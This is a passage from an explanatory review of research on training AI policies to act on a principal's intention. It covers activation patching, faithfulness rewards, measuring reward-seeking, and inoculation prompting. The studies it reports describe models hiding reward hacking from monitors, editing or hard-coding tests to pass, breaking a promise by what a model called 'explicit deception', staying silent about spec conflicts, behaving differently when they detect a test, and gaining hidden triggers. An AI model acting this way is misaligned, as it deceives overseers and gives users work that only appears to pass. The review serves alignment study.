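The mediator can also be inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a set of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or part of a word. *PatchLens* (2026) explains *activation patching*, which uses two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the model answers "Paris". In the second, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and it answers "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the inserted activation carries the difference between the prompts. The shift is Pearl's indirect effect, with the activation as the mediator instead of the note.

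Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used the method on prompts that differ only in the instruction. In one task, a prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of one field. They swapped the activations at the name of the requested field in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping them in early layers usually changed the answer to the other field's value. Swapping them after a certain layer, which they call the *onset*, rarely did. Swapping the activations at the last word before the answer had no effect before the onset and some effect after it. Tasks with two steps had their onset at about the same depth.

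The early changes are expected because replacing a word's activations in the first layers is almost the same as replacing the word. The sudden drop is more informative because it suggests that by the onset the model has already passed the instruction on to later positions, so the original word no longer matters.

As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian swapped activations at words that are the same in both prompts, and no answers changed. But in their examples these words come before the instruction, and Llama models process text from left to right, so the activations were identical in both runs and swapping them could not have changed an answer. The tasks also have one-word answers, and it would be harder to find where a model represents the intended reader when it writes whole summaries.

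Averaging over prompts can hide opposite effects at the same location. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions to avoid a particular word, and replaced the model's late activations with those from a run without the instruction. When the model had obeyed, the replacement raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, so the original activations had been suppressing the word. When the model had disobeyed, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the word more likely.

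### Large effects that are not specific

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything it encodes. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tried to isolate just the authority of a claim. Their prompts present a false claim, such as that grass is purple, either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Models accept the claim more often when it is presented as definite. Using separate prompts with true claims, they subtracted the average activation for rumours from the average for definite claims and treated the difference as an authority direction. They then swapped only the component along this direction between the two versions of each false claim, at eight layers.

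The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while random directions closed almost none of it. The measure adds the effects of the two swaps, from definite to rumour and from rumour to definite, so a mediator that carried the whole effect would score 200%. In Qwen, each swap carried about a third of the effect on average. By the same measure, the note about the reader would close (0.385 + 0.42) / 0.675 = 119% of the gap between auditor and public.

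Shih and colleagues then added more directions, derived from the prompts with false claims. On facts not used to find the directions, the average swap in Qwen carried 33% of the effect with one direction, 69% with two and 84% with four. However, the sets of two and four failed the controls. When the researchers shuffled the authority labels and rebuilt the directions, the shuffled pairs did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 attempts, and the shuffled sets of four did at least as well as the real set in 66 of 99. The added directions clearly influence which answer the model gives, but there is no good evidence that they represent authority in particular.

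The closer a mediator is to the output, the easier it is to get a large effect of this kind. Copying the entire activation at the last word in the last layer would copy the answer, whatever had caused it. A similar concern applies to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), in which Kumaran, Daw and colleagues added directions to the activations of Gemma 3 27B that raised or lowered its confidence. The model abstained less often when its confidence was higher. Their mediation analysis attributed most of this effect to confidence moving from the "no answer" option to the real answers, and less to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This is good evidence that the added directions work through confidence. But the confidence in each option almost determines which option the model picks, so this path was likely to carry a large share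 of the effect.

Information can also be easy to read from a model but have little effect. Shih and colleagues found that an authority direction learned from questions about countries almost perfectly separated definite claims from rumours in questions about states, and vice versa. Yet swapping activations along that direction at any single layer had a negligible effect. This resembles Kwon's result that some small models register a wish for recognition but still offer criticism.

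### Mentioning the right thing is not understanding it

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with a hidden prerequisite. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most of the models people had tried recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Each question also had a version without the prerequisite, which might say that the person only wants to buy a voucher. The two versions work like an intention pair because the best answer depends on what the person is trying to do.

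The researchers tested ten models with four prompting strategies, such as telling the model to list preconditions first. Between 91% and 99% of the correct answers mentioned the prerequisite. This percentage is not Pearl's indirect effect, because the models mentioned the prerequisite in 84% to 96% of all answers, so it would have been high even if mentioning the prerequisite did nothing. Mentioning it probably did help with the original questions, since answers that did so were correct 34 to 64 percentage points more often.

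The mention was an effective mediator, but the models also applied the prerequisite when it was no longer there. On average, the strategies raised accuracy on the original questions by only 1 to 4 points but widened the accuracy gap between the original and altered questions by 44 to 47 points.

A note about the reader can fail in the same way. If a policy writes "auditor" whenever that word appears in the request, the note could carry the entire effect of the intention in ordinary cases. But if the request were "The auditor has signed off, so now shorten this for the noticeboard", the policy would still write "auditor", which is now wrong, and keep the figures. A developer therefore has to test separately how the policy arrives at its notes and how it uses them.

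Li and colleagues also used a simple classifier to tell from two models' activations whether the prerequisite applied. It was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then replaced the activation at the last word with one from a prompt that stated the prerequisite explicitly. In Qwen, this multiplied the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the tempting wrong answer by about 600. In GPT-OSS, it made almost no difference. They conclude that GPT-OSS has the information but does not use it in its decision. That is plausible, but they swapped activations at only one layer and position, so the information could still affect the decision through others.

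### Rewarding the path

If a model's reasoning has too little influence on its answers, a developer could try to train the model directly to rely on it more. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They ran a mediation analysis on twelve models, with the written reasoning as the mediator, and found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. Their method, FRODO, trains one small model to write reasoning and another to answer from it.

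The answering model learns to give the right answer after correct reasoning and a different answer after altered reasoning. It also learns to score the right answer higher after correct reasoning than after altered, and this difference is a form of indirect effect. Accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.6 points higher on unfamiliar data. These gains are modest, and the models, all under 10 billion parameters, are now out of date.

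Teaching a model to follow altered reasoning means teaching it not to correct mistakes. Suppose the notes are as accurate as before. A policy that follows every note has an S of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, all of it indirect. A policy that follows the request even after a wrong note has an S of 1, all of it direct. The balanced own-intention reward, (1 + S)/2, is 0.85 for the first policy and 1 for the second. If the developer adds the indirect effect to the reward with a weight above 0.15 / 0.7 ≈ 0.21, the first policy gets the higher reward, even though it follows its mistakes. This conflict would disappear if the notes were always right, but a policy in training still gets some of them wrong.

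Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found side effects like this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on logic problems and number puzzles. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for reasoning that influenced the answer. Two existing bonuses, Early Answering and Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), are based on how much deleting part of the reasoning affects the answer. A model can earn more of either bonus by reasoning so thinly that its answer is close to a guess. With Early Answering, 41% of steps were informative, and with CIR, 31% were, compared with 52% when only correct answers earned a reward. Average length fell from 1,890 tokens to 350 and 316, respectively.

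Another existing bonus, Adding Mistakes, inserts errors into the reasoning and is larger if the answer changes. A model can increase this bonus by not checking its work. The share of responses with signs of self-correction fell from 18% to 12%, and on one type of puzzle the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

Yu and colleagues' own bonus keeps every step and shuffles the order. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's final answer, the score is

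F = ℓ(original reasoning) − average of ℓ(shuffled reasoning).

Only correct responses can receive the bonus, and the method ranks them against each other. The table compares the results. Acknowledged hints are cases where a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer and the model said so in its reasoning. Sycophancy measures how much the model gives in to such hints.

| Training | Accuracy on new puzzles | Acknowledged hints | Sycophancy |
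|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| With Early Answering | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| With CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| With Adding Mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| With CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

CRoS did best on accuracy and openness but worst on sycophancy, and the model also declined unanswerable questions less often. Yu and colleagues suspect that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more likely to carry whatever comes up in it into its answer, and that this may be an inherent drawback of rewarding causal influence. Another limitation is that the method computes ℓ with a frozen copy of the original model, so a high score shows that the original model would depend on the order of the steps, not that the trained policy does.

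### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward unchanged but change how the policy learns from it. They want the reasoning to be *sufficient* (the answer is predictable from it), *complete* (the prompt adds little information about the answer beyond the reasoning) and *necessary* (changing the reasoning changes the answer). Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, runs the model normally but lets only the positions in the written reasoning contribute directly to the weight update. Two other methods block the answer's access to the prompt during the update, and a fourth disturbs the model's representation of the prompt.

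In one test, each arithmetic problem came with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a small Gemma model increasingly followed wrong guesses and rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often. With CoT Gradient, it also solved more of the problems that had a wrong guess.

In another test, the model had to repair code but could pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. It learned to do this under every method, though three of the four made it more likely to write the trick down in its reasoning. On harder mathematics, a Qwen model trained without hints followed wrong hints at test time about as often with CoT Gradient as with ordinary training. With CoT Gradient, the hint appeared in its reasoning in about 90% of these cases, whereas with ordinary training this became less common over time.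 The main benefit is therefore for people who monitor the reasoning. The training might make it easier to catch a policy that follows a keyword instead of the intended reader, but it wouldn't necessarily fix the policy.

### What to reward in a stated account of the intention

These methods don't transfer directly to a note about the reader. CRoS has nothing to shuffle in a one-line note, and Yu and colleagues exclude reasoning with fewer than four steps. Completeness is too strict here because the summary must also depend on the inspection report, which the note doesn't contain. The developer should require only that, given the note and the report, knowing the intended reader adds little information about the summary. To train for this, they could try blocking the model's access to the words that name the reader during the update, while leaving the report visible.

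But a developer who assigned the intention by a coin toss already knows the right answer for both the note and the summary, so it is simpler to grade each against that intention and leave the link between them out of the reward. The policy then has no incentive to follow a wrong note, or to write a vague one to make its summary easier to disturb.

Mediation analysis is more useful here as a test, on cases kept out of training. If pasting in the other reader's note hardly changes the summary, a reward for accurate notes will do little to improve behaviour. It may also do harm by teaching the policy to describe the intention correctly in notes that are unconnected to what it does, which would mislead anyone who relies on them for monitoring. But a small indirect effect is not always a fault, since it also occurs when a policy acts correctly on a clear request despite its own mistaken note.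 The developer can tell these cases apart by checking the success rate after wrong notes.

### Acting for a reason

Even when an accurate note carries the whole effect, we still don't know why the policy keeps the figures. It might keep them so the auditor can check them, or because of its beliefs about the grader. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an agent's reasons as the intention with which it acts, meaning the agent's own intention, not its principal's.

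In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. The money was his reason, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

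More formally, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and U the agent's utility. Let O be a set of outcomes, which the definition fixes at the values they would take under π. The agent acts for the sake of O if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O fixed as under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition excludes side effects. The full definition also restricts the fixing to particular circumstances, so that an agent gets no credit for an outcome that would have happened by luck.

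Suppose a policy gains 1 if the auditor can check the totals and loses 0.2 if the summary is long. Keeping the figures allows the check but makes the summary long, so it is worth 0.8. Dropping them is worth 0. If the auditor could check the totals anyway, dropping the figures would be worth 1 and the policy would drop them, so enabling the check was the reason for keeping them. If the summary were going to be long anyway, dropping the figures would be worth −0.2 and the policy would still keep them, so the summary's length was not a reason.

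Nobody can read a model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test: guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin always was. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the formal definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so.

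Language models don't fully meet that standard, and the test's result can be hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated a French text that gave instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues consider two interpretations. GPT-4 may have recognised what the text described only when the user mentioned the explosive, in which case the test is wrong and GPT-4 had not meant to teach anyone. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm, in which case the test may be right.

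The inspection report would present the same problem. A developer could add a sentence to the request saying that the auditor already has the full table of figures. If the policy then drops the figures, it may have been including them so that the auditor could check them, or it may have taken the new sentence as a hint that the client wants a shorter summary.

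## When the model follows the grader or a cue instead

Reward-seeking is especially hard to rule out because, in training, the grader's preference changes whenever the principal's intention does. The table shows what a policy that follows the client would do with the figures, and what one that follows the grader would do.

| | Grader rewards keeping the figures | Grader rewards dropping them |
|---|---|---|
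| Client wants them kept | Occurs in training. Both policies keep them. | Does not occur. Only the policy that follows the client would keep them. |
| Client wants them dropped | Does not occur. Only the policy that follows the grader would keep them. | Occurs in training. Both policies drop them. |

Assigning the intention at random doesn't fill the empty cells, because the assignment also determines what a correct grader rewards. A more accurate grader makes this worse, since one that never makes mistakes leaves the two mismatched cells completely empty.

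After training, a policy that follows the grader has nothing to follow when no grader is present, and when the grader is flawed, the policy will do what the grader scores highly instead of what the client wants.

### Adding cases where the client and the grader disagree

Adding cases to fill the empty cells doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer adds public notices that the client wants summarized without figures, but an automatic checker gives full marks only to summaries with figures. If the checker sets the reward, training teaches the policy to follow the checker against the client's wishes. The developer could instead have a person read the summaries and reward the ones without figures. But that person is then the grader and agrees with the client, so the case belongs in a cell that training already covered.

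Such cases are still useful, because a policy that follows the checker will lose reward on them. But they don't penalise a policy that works out who is really assigning the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, note that broadening the training data is the standard way to correct a model that has learned the wrong rule, and that it may fail here for this reason.

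Let I be the response the client wants and G the response the grader rewards. A policy that always gives G earns 1 on every case the developer could include. A policy that always gives I earns Pr(I = G) on average. Following the client can therefore earn as much as following the grader, but never more.

This assumes that the policy can predict the grader perfectly. If its predictions are right with probability a, its average reward is only a, and following the client earns more whenever Pr(I = G) is greater than a. A developer can therefore help by making the grader accurate and by keeping the training environment free of clues about how the grader works. But a policy might follow the client only because that is its best guess at what the grader rewards, and it would then change its behaviour as soon as it had a better guess.

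### Rewards that depend on the model's internals

The argument also assumes that the reward depends only on what the policy does. Steven Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviourist" in *Reward Function Design*. He argues that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, and that a model will end up trying not to get caught. He suggests that rewards should also depend on what happens inside the model, much as he thinks human social instincts depend on a person's thoughts. His prediction is mainly about hypothetical AI that works like the brain. He extends it to language models only if they get most of their competence from reinforcement learning.

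Current models contain information that such a reward could use. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's reports on its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, steering activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

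A monitor that affects the reward becomes part of the grader, so the policy can earn more by representing the grader in a way that the monitor misses. Similarly, Ozer and Nti (2026) recount in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* that models have learned to hide *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a flawed grader, from monitors that read their written reasoning. Byrnes describes a more general risk that training can fit a model's motivations to the reward function so closely that the model exploits the function's errors. Stopping the training early might limit this, but he considers that too crude and offers no full solution. It seems safer to keep the monitor out of the reward and use it only for testing.

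### Why a prompt is a poor test

Evaluation avoids the problem with training because the developer can create a case in one of the empty cells and see what the policy does without changing it. In the simplest version, the prompt reveals what the grader rewards. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, the user asks for an odd number, but attached data shows that the grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave an even number. Across tests of this kind, two versions of o3 from partway through training did what the grader rewarded in 39% to 42% of runs.

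But a model can also recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the user and the grader as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. A developer who looked only at the answers would conclude that both models followed the user, when at least one was following an imagined grader.

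### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore keep the grader's preference out of the prompt. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that describe what the grader rewards, so that the model treats this as background knowledge. The documents never show an AI model acting on the preference, because the model being trained might simply imitate that behaviour.

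Changing only the belief about the grader gives ambiguous results. If a model learns that graders reward a certain coding style, it may infer that users like the style too and adopt it for their sake. This happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

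Their solution is to give each copy of the model two opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader wants a feature f and that another party, such as the users, wants the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies produce f, the measure is

Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) ).

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader. The logarithms put the rates on the log-odds scale, which makes changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes near 50%.

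Δ measures the grader's influence on the model relative to the other party's. Let g be the amount by which believing that the grader wants f, rather than the alternative, raises the log-odds of f, and let d be the same quantity for the other party. If the two effects are additive, Δ = g − d, so a model that gives both parties equal weight scores zero, as does a model that ignores both.

The researchers used three features of Python code that are a matter of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They first checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please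 users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this copy had learned its role least well and that the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, because the training did move Δ towards users. This shift also suggests that a change in Δ between two versions of a model is more reliable than the sign of a single Δ.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

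The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint had 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the growth probably isn't only due to later checkpoints learning more from the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises.

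Another set of documents was about honesty instead of coding style. They described either a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

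| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint seems to have kept its promises in the 9% condition because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This looks like good behaviour, but the leadership in that condition wanted the task done. The researchers picked one transcript from the other condition as an illustration. In it, the checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader only runs tests, and decided to break its promise. It called its plan "explicit deception". The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to the grader's preference in a task where it could falsify a report to regulators.

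The percentages are less informative than the gaps between them. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before fine-tuning, probably because the documents mention honesty so often.

Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had rewarded a copy of gpt-oss-120b for passing unit tests, and it had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to one coding-style choice and found an average shift towards the grader of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in this copy. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

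### How far the results reach

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released model behaves. The tasks were mostly short. The fine-tuned models sometimes failed to recall the documents while working, even when they could answer questions about them, so a Δ near zero might only mean that the documents had little effect. Future models might also notice that someone has implanted a belief, which would make them as hard to test as models that recognise a conflict in a prompt.

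For the inspection report, a developer could fine-tune one copy of the policy on documents saying that graders prefer summaries with figures and clients generally prefer them without. A second copy would be fine-tuned on documents that reverse these preferences. Each request would still say who the summary is for. If both copies keep the figures for auditors and drop them for the public, the policy is following the request. If the copies differ, the developer can see which party's supposed preference overrode the request.

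### Coding tasks with a contradictory test

Ozer and Nti studied the conflict between a grader and a principal's instructions without changing the model. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One specification described a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They asked the model to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted it as cheating if the model edited the test file or changed its code to pass the faulty test.

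Each model attempted 120 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120.

The researchers then added an instruction to follow the specification over a contradictory test, leave the test failing, and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs. The researchers had not planned this condition originally, but the effect is far too large to be chance.

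In the runs in which they cheated, the models recognised the conflict between the specification and the tests in their reasoning 97% of the time, but explained it clearly to the user only 30% of the time. Kimi K3 did so in 70 of its 83 cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120. This suggests that the models weren't simply trying to follow the principal and misjudging the intention, since they would have had little reason to be quiet if they had believed that the principal wanted the faulty test to pass. Misjudgement is still a possible explanation for the five models that chose wrongly, because the original prompt left part of the intention latent by not saying whether the specification or the tests mattered more.

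The added instruction can't settle the question because it also described reporting a conflict as acceptable, so a policy that aims only for acceptance would comply too. A better clue comes from a note in half of the original runs, which warned that a human auditor would review every file change. The note changes who is checking but not what the code should do. It reduced cheating from 97% to 75% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% in Kimi K3, and had no clear effect on the other models that cheated. Across the five models in the original plan, the effect was not statistically significant. The two models that responded may have been reacting to oversight, but they could also have taken the note as a sign that the principal cared about the rules.

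Whatever the reason, a developer who can foresee a conflict should state the priority in the prompt.

### Changing the request to fit a flawed reward

Sometimes a developer knows that the grader is wrong but can't easily fix it. Suppose the grader gives full marks only to summaries with figures, even for public notices. Ordinary training would teach the policy to ignore the reader. *Inoculation prompting* changes the request instead of the grader. In training, the request becomes "Shorten this for the noticeboard, but keep all the figures". The stated intention now agrees with what the grader rewards, so the case moves from a mismatched cell of the table to a matching one. After training, clients use the normal request, and the developer hopes the policy will drop the figures.

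Two 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues). Tan and colleagues propose that it works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Suppose a policy keeps the figures in public notices with probability p, and the developer fine-tunes it on a notice that contains them. The example raises the log-odds of keeping the figures by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If p is 0.05 under the normal request, 1 − p is 0.95. If the altered request raises p to 0.90, 1 − p is only 0.10, so training puts less pressure on the policy to change in general. With GRPO, if all the responses in a group keep the figures because the request asked for them, the policy learns nothing about figures from the comparison.

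In the simplest experiment by Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish". When that sentence was removed after training, the model answered in capitals but in English. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model in training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour for three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

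Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model later wrote correct solutions more often, and hard-coded answers less often, than when the prompts didn't ask for it. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training, presumably because the bad solutions still taught it to write valid Python.

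In another test, users in the training data always proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems, which taught the model to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this effect, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing prompts before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of five tests, how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour before training correlated with its later effectiveness at between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow any of the prompts, so the results gave no basis for choosing one. The method also requires the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance.

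### Results in reinforcement learning

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its Claude models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic researchers that it reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%. The paper also notes that in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples, a prompt that permits an exploit can lead the model to try it more often.

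Other results are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time when a sentence in the training prompt pointed to it, and almost never when the researchers removed that sentence. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks with no countermeasure exploited the grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. With inoculation prompting, the rate was still between 23% and 45%, depending on the system prompt, and it varied widely between runs. A method that adds a penalty during training worked better.

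Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on coding problems with incorrect tests, which it learned to exploit in nearly every case. Without an inoculation prompt, which called the exploits acceptable, it also became more willing to blackmail people and to frame a colleague. With the prompt, it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to exploit tests. Jose and Stastny mention that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation on other models.

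The researchers also tried to inoculate the model by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debates. But when it learned to exploit the tests, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Training on invented documents did work when the researchers used it to create a new association instead of overriding an old one.

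This is relevant to the study of o3, which also used invented documents. Beliefs about quotation marks are new to a model, so the documents should implant them fairly well, but a belief that OpenAI's leadership wants tasks completed at the expense of honesty may have to compete with what the model already knows. However, Højmark and colleagues only need the belief to affect the model's current behaviour. It doesn't have to affect what the model learns from later training.

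### Unwanted triggers

An inoculated model often keeps the unwanted behaviour and shows it when something in its input resembles the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes it claim to be Hitler when a question asks for a certain answer format. To inoculate it, they added the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without the prompt, nine of the ten inoculated models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with the prompt, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

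These models responded to the words in the prompt rather than to their meaning. A policy inoculated with "keep all the figures" might likewise keep them when a client writes "do not keep all the figures". A developer who tested the policy only on normal requests would not discover this spurious sensitivity.

Triggers can also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the person mentioned a road trip instead.

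Training a model on its own responses helps to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When given that prompt again after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. With self-written training answers, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning led to no misaligned answers. Not every model they tried showed this benefit. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem without eliminating it.

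### Proposed repairs

One repair resembles adding the missing half of an intention pair. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, assume that the developer can identify a few clean training examples, which show the desired behaviour without the unwanted one. They give these examples varied prompts that don't request the unwanted behaviour, including negations of the inoculation prompt, and inoculate only the rest. Clean examples were 5% of their data, repeated to make up 25% of the training. In all six tests, this method led to less unwanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation when the prompt didn't request it. Mislabelled clean examples made the problem worse. For the inspection report, the developer could write a few correct public notices and pair them with the normal request and with "do not keep all the figures".

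The model still misbehaves if someone types the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a password to the prompt in training and later removing the password from users' messages. In their tests, wrong or altered passwords had much less effect than the right one. But Africa and Holmes (2026) found in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that variants of a password could bring the behaviour back.

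Africa and Holmes replace the inoculation prompt with a new token, a unit of text added to the model's vocabulary that users can't type. They teach the unmodified model what the token means using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. They then train with the token and delete it before release. In their main tests, when someone typed the English description of the trait, models trained this way gave misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, compared with 12% to 32% for models trained with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. The token didn't work for harassment or for agreeing with users' mistakes. The method also hides the trait instead of removing it. In two of three models, the researchers could bring much of the trait back with a prompt they found by using the model's weights.

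Riché and colleagues use an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, in place of a prompt. They train one adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, freeze it while they train a second on the task, and then discard the first. The basic version created no unexpected triggers in three tests where inoculation prompting created several, and it worked for behaviours that no prompt could produce. However, it preserved less of the desired behaviour.

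*Evaluation-conditioned training* changes what the prompt says about the grader. Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for checking sums, but also gave it some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. The training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the prompt after training described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions, but three of the nine training runs showed no real improvement. In a second test, on political bias, the method raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, though the model had scored 82.0% before it learned from biased articles.

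This method rewards the model for adapting to a description of its grader, which may strengthen reward-seeking. That is a particular drawback for a developer who wants the model to follow its principal, so it would be sensible to measure Δ before and after such training.

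## How well counterfactual training carries over to new cases

A developer can write intention pairs for only a few kinds of intention, and clients will have many others. The pairs are therefore much more useful if training a policy to distinguish auditors from the public also makes it better at following kinds of intention that were not in its training data. Intention pairs are a form of *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds minimally edited copies of training examples, where the edit either changes the correct answer or preserves it. Researchers have tested whether such training carries over for longest in text classification, and more recently in reward models and robots.

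### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse. The workers had to produce text that made sense and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

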